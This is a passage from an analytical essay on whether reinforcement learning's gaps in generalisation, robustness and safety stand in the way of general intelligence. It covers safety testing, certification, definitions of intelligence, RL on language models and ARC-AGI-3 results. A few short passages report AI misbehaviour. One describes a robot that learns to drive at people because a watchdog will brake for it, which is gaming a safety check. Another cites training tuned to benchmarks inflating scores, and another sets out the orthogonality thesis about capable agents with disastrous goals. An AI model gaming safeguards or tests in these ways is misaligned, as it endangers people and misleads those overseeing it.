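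It is also unclear how much RL contributed to Gemini Robotics 2.5. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder writes that robotics laboratories still rely mainly on imitation, in which a model learns to copy recorded human actions. Vedder regards unreliability as a weakness of that approach and calls getting RL to work for robots the field's last research task. If Gemini Robotics 2.5 was also trained mainly by imitation, its failures are evidence about learned robot control in general, but they don't show that RL is at fault. On Vedder's account, more RL is the most likely way to reduce them.

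### Working around the gaps

Engineers can often make an imperfect policy usable by changing what surrounds it. The simplest way is to narrow the conditions in which it operates. For example, a warehouse can give its robot a fenced aisle, paint the floor to keep friction constant and limit the robot's speed. The robot then has less need to generalise, but the warehouse has to maintain those conditions. The robot is also less flexible. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that an agent that no longer learns after training is suitable only for strictly regulated, static environments.

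A backup controller, or watchdog, takes over when the policy is about to break a limit. It can be much simpler than the policy because it only needs to stop the robot, not deliver parcels. Shields are a more elaborate version of this. Both papers by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn against relying on a watchdog, partly because the agent may learn to rely on it too. If the watchdog brakes whenever the robot comes too close to a person, and nothing in the robot's training penalises this, the robot may learn to drive straight at people because the watchdog will always stop it in time.

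That habit would make accidents more frequent even with an excellent watchdog. If the watchdog fails once in 10,000 interventions and the robot needs one intervention a day, it will collide about once every 27 years. If it needs 100 a day, it will collide about once every 100 days. Penalising the robot for each intervention during training therefore helps.

Human takeover has a similar weakness, because people need time to react. Kaufmann and colleagues put expert drone pilots' average reaction time at 220 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 44 centimetres in that time, and a supervisor who has watched it work perfectly for six hours will react more slowly than those pilots. Whittlestone and colleagues add that some systems make hundreds of small decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. They suggest that people could review decisions afterwards, or the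 system could switch itself off and alert someone when a reading passes a set threshold. Switching off works for a robot that is safe when it stands still, but not for a drone in mid-air.

Releasing a new policy in stages limits the harm from failures that other measures miss. The policy can first be tested on recorded data, then control one robot at walking pace under supervision, and later control the whole fleet. The test on recorded data is very important because a system's owners usually require a minimum level of performance before they let a new policy control it.

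Engineers can use old records to estimate how well a new policy would do by reweighting the outcomes recorded under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose the left aisle half the time, with an average reward of 8, and the right aisle half the time, with an average reward of 4. The new policy will choose the left aisle 75% of the time. Each recorded trip down the left aisle counts 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times, and each trip down the right aisle counts 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 7, compared with 6 for the old policy.

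This works well for one choice but poorly for a long series, because the weights multiply. After 20 such choices, an episode that always went left has a weight of about 3,300, and one that always went right has a weight of about a millionth. The estimate then depends mostly on a handful of records. The method is therefore most reliable when the new policy differs little from the old one, which is another reason to release changes gradually.

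### What testing can show before release

Suppose a robot has completed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 picks without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that the robot fails in at most about one pick in 1,000. At 1,000 picks a day, the test takes three days.

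To show with the same confidence that a serious accident is rare, for example that a robot injures someone at most once in a million hours, the company needs about three million hours without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach that total. If one injury occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that neither the robots nor their surroundings change. Strictly, the count has to restart from zero whenever the policy is retrained or a robot moves to a new kind of building.

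A backup controller can greatly reduce the amount of testing, because the company can test it and the policy separately. Suppose 3,000 hours of driving show that the policy needs the backup at most once in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 staged emergencies show that the backup fails at most once in 1,000 interventions. These results suggest at most one accident in a million hours, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. This estimate is valid only if the two fail independently and the staged emergencies resemble real ones. If they share a camera, for example, a smear on the lens could both cause a dangerous situation and prevent the backup from detecting it.

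### Getting more from fewer tests

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more common in a simulator than in reality, then corrects the estimated accident rate for the difference. Suppose a person steps out in front of the robot once in 10,000 deliveries, and the robot hits the person in 1 out of 100 such cases. The accident rate is one in a million deliveries, so a tester who ran 10,000 ordinary simulated deliveries would have only a 1% chance of seeing an accident.

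The tester can instead make someone step out in half of the simulated deliveries. That is 5,000 times as often as in reality, so each resulting accident counts as 1/5,000 of an accident. In 10,000 simulated deliveries, about 50 accidents will occur, which together count as 50/5,000 = 0.01 of an accident. Dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million, with a typical error of about 14%.

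The saving depends on three assumptions. The tester must know how often people step out. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the accident rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator must also show correctly what the robot does next, and the sim-to-real gap is hard to close here because engineers have little real data on near-collisions. Finally, the tester must have thought of the danger. If the robot also tends to hit people who are crouching, and nobody in the simulator crouches, the estimate will leave those accidents out.

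A certified lower bound on return replaces some testing with a proof. Xu and colleagues count certification among the open questions of the field, but researchers can already certify agents against limited changes to their observations. In one method, called policy smoothing, the agent deliberately adds random noise to each observation before it chooses an action. If the noise is large compared with the changes an attacker makes, the noisy observations look much the same with or without the attack, so the attack can't alter the agent's behaviour by much. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee is:

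p_attacked ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_clean) − B/σ )

Here p_clean is the agent's chance of success without an attack, p_attacked is its chance under attack, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. B is the total size of the attack, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the episode.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 99% of deliveries with noise of 20 centimetres added to its distance readings. Against an attack with a total size of 20 centimetres, it is guaranteed to succeed at least 91% of the time. If a delivery is worth 10 and a failure 0, its average return is at least 9.1. But an attacker who shifts the reading by 5 centimetres at each of 100 steps makes an attack with a total size of 50 centimetres, and the guarantee falls to 43%. The robot may do much better in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

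The guarantee also depends on p_clean, which the tester still has to measure in the conditions where the robot will work. It holds only if the attack stays within the assumed size, and it does not cover a slippery floor, which changes the dynamics rather than the observations. The added noise can also make the robot worse at its job.

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, address unfamiliar tasks directly. They consider a family of tasks in which each differs from the one before in a regular way. For the warehouse robot, the delivery desk might move one metre to the left each week, while the obstacles stay where they are. From examples of successful deliveries in the first few weeks, they train a network to compute a "certificate", a number that measures progress. It has to meet four conditions:

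- It is zero or more in every safe state along the example routes.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the robot reaches the desk.
- It is lower at the start of each week's route than at the end of the previous week's.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.

If a route starts with a certificate of 10 and the number falls by at least 0.5 at each step, the robot must reach the desk within 20 steps, or the number would drop below zero. The robot also cannot pass through an unsafe state, because the number is negative there. Subramanian and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that every example route reaches its goal safely.

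However, the proof covers only the examples. The method assesses a new agent by running it on later tasks and counting how often it breaks the conditions. In the experiments, agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks, and the count also showed where an agent went wrong, which a plain success rate does not. The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is untrue of a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. It also needs successful examples and a family of tasks that changes in a regular way. An agent that takes a safe detour unlike any of the examples could break the conditions without doing anything dangerous. The count can help a company choose between two robots, but it doesn't estimate how often the chosen one will hit somebody.

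## Why would these gaps stand in the way of general intelligence?

Zhou and colleagues gave no argument for their claim about general intelligence, but one would probably look like this, where "the gap" stands for poor generalisation, poor robustness or poor safety:

1. Agents trained by RL have the gap.
2. The gap is hard to close as long as agents learn from reward.
3. An agent with the gap cannot be generally intelligent.
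4. It is therefore hard to reach general intelligence through RL.

The argument might hold for some gaps but not others. Experiments on many agents support the first premise but provide much less evidence about whether better training could close the gaps.

### Two definitions that require generalisation

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is a weighted sum over environments:

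Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

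Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very badly on this measure because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess is 30 bits longer than the one for some simple game, a perfect score at chess adds only about a billionth as much as a perfect score at the simple game. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because the crude program can learn something in almost any environment.

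An agent that does well only in its training environments has the same fault as Deep Blue. But the measure does not require zero-shot generalisation, because an agent here is any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far, and such a rule can include a learning algorithm. A robot that starts out clumsy in every new warehouse but learns fast can still score well if enough reward is left once it has learned.

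Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on many environments but rejects this justification. Other weights could rank the same agents differently. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

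In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet prefers to measure machines against people. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its practice and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two robots start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard in a new kind of warehouse, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the first is more intelligent.

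On this definition, an agent can close a generalisation gap without becoming much more intelligent. In the CoinRun experiments, the deeper network nearly closed its gap by training on more levels. Chollet would call this local generalisation, which means handling new examples from a familiar source. An agent capable of broad generalisation could, for example, walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation, which he equates with general intelligence, means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

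Chollet also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. A robot trained with domain randomisation may cope with a floor it has never driven on, but some of the credit belongs to its engineers, who foresaw slippery floors when they chose the range of friction for training.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. On either definition, an agent that fails at most unfamiliar tasks, even after practice, is not generally intelligent. For generalisation, the third premise is therefore true almost by definition, and the dispute is about whether RL can close the gap.

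### What an average leaves out

Safety and robustness are harder to connect to these definitions. Legg and Hutter's measure is an average, so a rare disaster hardly affects it. Rewards are never negative, so the worst that can happen to an agent is that it earns nothing more. If a robot that would otherwise score 0.9 in some warehouse has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying itself at the start, its score falls only to 0.8991.

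Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the 13th note, "Yes" is the sensible answer, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the most intelligent choice, given what the player knew, even though a less intelligent player who said "No" would survive by luck.

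Harm to other people counts only if it lowers the agent's reward.

### Robustness and causal models

The best-developed link between robustness and intelligence involves causal models. A causal model describes which things influence which, so it can predict what will happen if someone changes one of them. For example, wet umbrellas by the door are a sign that the ramp is slippery, but a causal model would predict that removing them will not dry the ramp.

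*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Each shift changes one or more variables, such as the position of an object, and the agent knows what the change is. Adapting to unknown changes would be harder, so it would require at least as much knowledge.

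The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Take the robot that chose between a level route worth 3 and a ramp worth 10 if it stayed upright and −50 if it tipped over. It should use the ramp only if its chance of tipping over is below 7/60. A tester who knows these rewards, but not how slippery the ramp is, could proceed as follows:

1. Tell the robot that the floor will be dry, but that with probability r someone will pour oil on the ramp, which is certain to tip it over. Raise r until the robot switches to the level route. Suppose this happens at r = 1/54. If p is the chance of tipping over on a dry ramp without oil, then (1 − r)p + r = 7/60, so p is 0.1.
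2. Tell the robot that there will be no oil, but that the floor will be wet with probability q. Suppose it switches at q = 1/6. Then (1 − q) × 0.1 + q × p_wet = 7/60, so the chance of tipping over on a wet ramp, p_wet, is 0.2.

The tester has learned from the robot's choices alone that water doubles the risk. The robot could switch at the right points only because its policy already contained that information. If the robot sometimes chooses a route that is worse by up to 0.1, the tester's estimate of p may be off by about 0.0017. Richens and Everitt prove that when an agent's regret (its shortfall from the best expected reward) is small, the error grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any of these shifts.

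The theorem applies only if the agent does well under all such shifts, including shifts in variables it cannot see, and if its decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. The robot's choice of route meets the second condition because it does not change how slippery the ramp is. In an ordinary MDP, however, each action helps to determine the next state, so the theorem as it stands does not cover most RL. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on removing it.

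A more basic difficulty is that the theorem shows that robust agents have causal models, while the argument about general intelligence requires that generally intelligent agents be robust. An agent might have an excellent causal model and still fail under a disturbance because it plans badly or misinterprets its camera input. KataGo shows that a highly skilled agent can still play terribly in the worst case, at least within one game.

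The theorem also leaves open whether RL can produce robust agents. Richens and Everitt argue that training for reward in many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn causes, but that this doesn't help if the agent cannot learn them from its training data. RL has one advantage over learning from recordings, because an agent can run experiments by acting. A robot that mops a ramp and then drives up it can find out how water affects the drive. But it cannot experiment with things it cannot change, such as the weather.

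### General agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about new goals in a familiar environment. A goal can have up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, such as fetching a parcel, scanning it and delivering it. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone with access to the agent's policy can then work out the environment's transition probabilities, with an error of at most

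√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition.

The method again relies on choices. For example, a tester might ask the robot to drive forward 50 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most k wheel slips or more than k. If an optimal robot chooses "more than k" when k is 0 and "at most k" when k is 1, the chance of a slip on each drive must be between about 1.4% and 3.3%.

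Suppose the robot manages 50-step goals at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If "forward" really works 98% of the time, the formula limits the error to 3 percentage points. For 500-step goals, the limit is below 1 point. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a good deal about how its environment works, even if nobody gave it a world model or trained it to build one. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the next step need not have learned any of this.

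When the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is a fair summary if "general-purpose" means what it does in the theorem, but the theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the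 agent uses it to plan.

None of this counts against RL. It implies that an RL agent with general abilities would have a world model, which it could have learned through ordinary training. But it does partly explain the word "challenging" in the 2023 sentence. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where no one can learn such a model in advance, the agent will have to keep learning as it acts. Adapting to new environments is even harder, because it requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

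The formula also shows how a competent agent could be ignorant of rare dangers. If an accident has a probability of one in 1,000, the permitted error for 50-step goals is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times that probability, so the robot's policy could treat the accident as impossible. The permitted error falls below the accident's probability only when the goals have more than 2,200 steps.

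### Does competence require safety?

An agent that learns by trial and error in the real world has to survive its errors to keep learning. If each new situation carries a 1% chance of an accident that permanently ends its learning, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 100 new situations and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. A general agent would have to master far more situations than that, so it would need to act carefully while it was still far from competent.

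Proofs about learning often avoid this problem by assuming that mistakes are reversible. The theorem about world models, for example, requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal accidents. When such accidents are possible, the robot at the unknown door must either risk falling down the stairwell or give up a possible shortcut.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists "safe learning" (avoiding fatal mistakes while learning) among the problems that recur in research agendas on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The review presents it as a problem to solve so that AGI is safe, not as a reason AGI would be hard to build.

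The argument that accidents stand in the way of general intelligence applies only to accidents that stop the agent from learning. A robot that injures someone and drives on can still learn. Software can also survive accidents that would kill an animal. If 100 robots share what they learn and one falls down a stairwell, the other 99 can learn from the recording. And an agent can fail any number of times in a simulator, in a game or at mathematics. The argument is strong only for skills that an agent must practise in the physical world because no simulator is good enough, and only if mistakes there do too much damage to repeat.

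Another, more direct objection is that a very capable agent can be unsafe. Everitt and colleagues summarise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could pursue a goal that is disastrous for people, and its intelligence would make it better at achieving it. Much of the research on AGI safety would be unnecessary if a machine had to be safe before it could be generally intelligent.

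The two sides are partly talking about different things. The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, and does not show that an agent could become competent while constantly having accidents it was trying to avoid. A generally intelligent agent should be able to respect a limit, because "deliver the parcels without going near anyone" is itself a task, and one that many people can do. If an agent fails at this task when its reward depends on it, that is evidence against its general competence. An agent that could stay away from people but has no reason to is dangerous, but its behaviour is not evidence against its intelligence. The safety experiments with CPO and Lagrangian methods are evidence that agents can lack this ability, because those agents were trained to respect limits and some still broke them.

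### People have the same gaps

A gap in safety, robustness or generalisation does not necessarily rule out general intelligence, because people, the standard example of it, have such gaps too. They crash cars, fall for optical illusions and lose their savings to fraud. Chollet points out that people solve navigation puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three and practically not at all in four.

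Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so a gap reduces it without ruling it out. The third premise must therefore be about the size of the gap, and anyone who uses the argument has to say how large a gap is too large.

Comparisons with people are also not straightforward. An attacker can play a frozen copy of KataGo millions of times in search of a weakness, but nobody can do that to a person, so the worst-case performance of people is largely unknown. People also learn under protection. A child learns to cross the road while holding someone's hand, in a town with kerbs and traffic lights, much as robots work with fenced aisles and backup controllers provided by engineers. If we count people as generally intelligent despite this help, it is hard to see why a machine should have to do without it.

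### Can learning from reward close the gaps?

The second premise, that the gaps are hard to close as long as agents learn from reward, is where researchers disagree most.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) come close to denying that these gaps stand in the way. They hypothesise that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and generalisation. A kitchen robot that earns reward for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. On this view, the agents in CoinRun generalised badly because their world was too simple to require anything better. The hypothesis has a weakness, because it does not specify how much experience an agent would need. Even if it were true, an agent that needed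 a million years in the kitchen would be useless.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that systems trained on human data will be limited by that data. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience over long periods, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. They expect such agents to adapt when something changes or breaks, which would address part of the robustness and generalisation gaps. But learning in the world also exposes people to the agent's mistakes, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

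Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, and Khurram Javed, his former student, take this further. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they put forward the "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations will always need updating. If they are right, a policy with frozen weights will always have a generalisation gap, however many levels it trains on. They propose letting the weights keep changing. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and Javed favour. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but has not yet done so.

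Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, is more critical of existing systems. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who does very well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours, while another student does very well after only 100. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies make the problem worse when they design RL training around the tests they want their models to pass, because the scores then improve more than the models' usefulness. His argument is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

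Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn vision and movement so quickly, but not why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, since these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be an internal sense of how well they are doing, which lets a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours without waiting for a score. In RL, a value function does this job by estimating future reward, but Sutskever thinks it would mainly speed up training and would not by itself fix generalisation.

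He takes the fact that people learn so well as proof that the gap can be closed, and says he has ideas about how to do it that he cannot discuss. He also told Patel that a human being "is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He therefore imagines a superintelligent system as something like an eager 15-year-old who can learn any job, and expects its deployment to include a period of trial and error. Safe exploration would then be a practical concern even for a system that generalises as well as people do.

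Sutskever, Sutton and Javed all think that current training leaves a serious gap, but none of them blames reward itself. Sutton and Javed want agents to learn from reward all the time. Sutskever comes closest to the second premise when he suggests that RL may make models "a little too single-minded", but he offered this as the more whimsical of two explanations for the models' odd mistakes.

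## Have language models overtaken the argument?

The agents in the 2022 survey mostly started with random weights and learned one family of tasks by trial and error. An agent trained on CoinRun, for example, began with no knowledge of walls, coins or language. Today's leading systems start as language models, neural networks trained on an enormous amount of text, and their developers then apply RL. Some of the older agents' weaknesses may have come from knowing nothing beyond their training tasks, and today's systems won't necessarily share them.

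### Text first, rewards second

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of documents. In the second, developers give it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or code that must pass a set of tests. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward, usually given once at the end, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

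The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in 2025, with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares the answers with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose two of the model's eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

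This is why pretraining matters so much. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will produce at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of eight attempts, which is enough to learn from. A model that solves it once in a million attempts will do so in about one group in 125,000. A network with random weights would practically never produce a correct proof by chance.

### Does RL add abilities or bring out old ones?

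If RL can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, RL may have contributed little to the breadth of today's systems. Two papers from 2025 framed the dispute.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked examples. The study used a model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model had to find its way through a city. It trained with compass directions ("turn north") and was tested with relative ones ("turn left").

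With text descriptions, RL raised accuracy under the new card rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In the navigation task, RL raised per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The pattern was the same when the model worked from images. Supervised fine-tuning had evidently taught the model the old rule so firmly that it could no longer follow a new one. RL did not have this effect, but 15% is still a poor score at a simple card game, and each test changed only one rule.

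Yue and colleagues (2025) reached a less flattering conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let a model try each problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of solving the problem this way is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained by RL did better with one attempt, but the same models without RL overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was about nine percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

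Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 1% before RL. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score rises from 15.5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from about 96% to 50% with 256 attempts, if one success counts as solving the problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of solutions it tries.

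Later papers disputed this on two grounds. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the original model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on logic puzzles and science questions as well as maths and code. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt, and it improved most where the original model was weakest.

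So RL can add something new if it runs long enough on varied tasks, but a short run mostly makes a model more consistent. That consistency is useful because most users want one good answer and can't pick the right one out of 256. For the claim about general intelligence, it matters more that the two stages can be combined. The claim could be false of agents that learn from text first, even if it may well be true of agents that learn from reward alone.

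### Do the gains reach messy tasks?

All of these tests had answers that a program could check, which most jobs lack. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers what might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario where models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, while a "persistent sim-to-real gap" slows progress on everything else. The robot hand had the same problem with the Rubik's cube. Millidge thought this scenario unlikely, because RL on language models already generalises to some extent in practice.

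John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said he has repeatedly watched a new model amaze people, who begin to find it stupid after using it for a month or so. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but the areas where it has poor judgement or cannot check its own work still slow down the whole job.

Some evidence for Schulman's view came in November 2026 from the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, which is far higher than anything asked of the agents in the 2022 survey.

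### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests more directly whether a system can cope with something new. Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, designed it with colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. There are 135 games, 25 of them public, and the designers made the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

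The score depends on how many actions the system needs the first time it plays a game. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a* actions, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for unusually quick solutions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

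The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median performance among those who completed it, so it leaves out the people who got stuck.

StochasticGoose, an agent trained by RL from scratch, won the preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 12.58%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes how it used a small neural network to learn, while playing, which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level, and in one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it worked out what was clickable. The organisers admitted that random search could beat some of the preview games,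 and they made the final games more resistant to it. StochasticGoose scored 0.25% on the full set.

Language models did no better at first. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system could get that score by finishing the first level of one game in 13 at human speed and nothing else. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%.

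Six months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on private games. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. The model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each game into a short set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented, and using them to plan.

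The table also includes two other reports. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) gives the best verified score as of July, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
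| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

These systems work out the goal of a new game, whereas the agents trained on CoinRun could not work out its goal after thousands of levels. Their weights stay fixed while they play, so this is zero-shot generalisation under the definitions used for the older agents.

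### Which part of the system earned the gain?

Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits the harness, the software around the model that stores its notes and passes on its moves. There is good evidence that harnesses matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI had not understood why a model that could settle an old conjecture in graph theory did so badly at two-dimensional puzzles.

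More elaborate harnesses produced larger gains on the public games. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on these games in ARC Prize's evaluation and 85.1% inside a more elaborate harness. The harness made it write a program that modelled each game and treat every batch of moves as an experiment. The two runs had different budgets, so the comparison is rough. Zeng and colleagues reached 95% with the same family of models and 99% with Anthropic's. However, when a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a different model or setting and kept the better result, which inflates the average.

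Scores on public games are also weak evidence of generalisation, because the people who build a harness can study the games first, and much of the resulting system's intelligence is theirs. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one other game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

The provider adapter, by contrast, contains nothing specific to these games. It lets the model retain its earlier reasoning. The guessing game of Ghosh and colleagues showed that an agent usually needs memory to do well in an unfamiliar context. A person who forgot everything but a page of notes after each move would also play badly. It therefore seems fair to count memory as part of the agent.

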